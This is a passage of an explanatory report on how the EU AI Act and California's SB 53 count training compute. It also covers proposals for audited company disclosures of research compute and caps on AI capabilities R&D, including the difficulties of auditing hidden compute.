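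### What the law counts

At Llama 3's training speed, 1.4 billion H100-hours would amount to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 10²⁷ at half that speed. That is 100 to 200 times the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Act counts only the compute used for a single model, so most of OpenAI's research compute would not count toward the threshold.

The count matters to companies because penalties can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Commission's guidelines exclude experiments that only teach the developer's staff something.

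Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that if a developer makes a small model by distilling a larger one, or by compressing it to use less precise numbers, the guidelines count the larger model's compute toward the small model's total. A model distilled from Llama 3 with 10²⁴ FLOP of its own would therefore count as 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the same developer spent 10²⁵ FLOP on ablations and used only the conclusions, that compute would not be counted.

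A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold.

California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers, uses a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but the definition does not mention preliminary experiments or synthetic data. The law's stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, regardless of how much research they do.

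Counting experiments toward these thresholds would make them much harder to apply. Llama 3's final run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model would cross California's threshold if its total development compute were more than 2.6 times that amount. It would stay below the threshold at the standard median of 2.2 times, but would be well above it at Olmo 3's 5.6 times. Regulators would also need a rule for dividing the compute used in shared experiments between models.

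A model threshold that excludes experiments can miss growth in research. A regulator who watched only OpenAI's largest training runs would probably have seen compute fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, even though the company's R&D spending was rising quickly.

### A proposal for audited disclosures

A few researchers want companies to report their research compute directly. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that such reports are necessary for almost any plan to slow AI development. If a government delayed only large training runs, companies could keep experimenting and finding better methods, and capabilities could jump when it approved a run.

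Larsen and Dean published a detailed proposal in November 2026 for companies to log every job and publish audited totals. A company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't. It might publish the results every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group.

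At first, the disclosures would be part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires companies to publish. Larsen and Dean want to move them as soon as possible to a channel with real penalties for false statements, such as financial filings.

They also propose capping the share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D, and roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their example, a company cuts capabilities work from 66% of its compute to 20% and raises serving customers from 19% to 51%. These percentages are illustrative, not measurements from any company.

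The hardest part may be deciding what counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they concede that many cases are borderline and that they have no crisp definition. A company under a cap would have a strong reason to label borderline projects as safety research. The proposed log records the code and datasets for R&D jobs but not which model each job was for, so separating experiments from final runs would take more work.

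Hidden compute is the other main problem. Lifland points out that auditors must check both that the chips they can see are doing what the company says and that the company is using no others. A company could rent capacity under another name or have a partner run its experiments. Executives could lie, and staff could hide work from executives.

Larsen and Dean accept that their basic scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies more reason to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any detail.

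People also disagree about whether a compute cap is the right tool. The main alternative is to make companies wait before using their newest models for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) conclude that a cap is about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Lifland argues that a waiting period would need much the same auditing, since a company could otherwise run the restricted model on unaudited chips.
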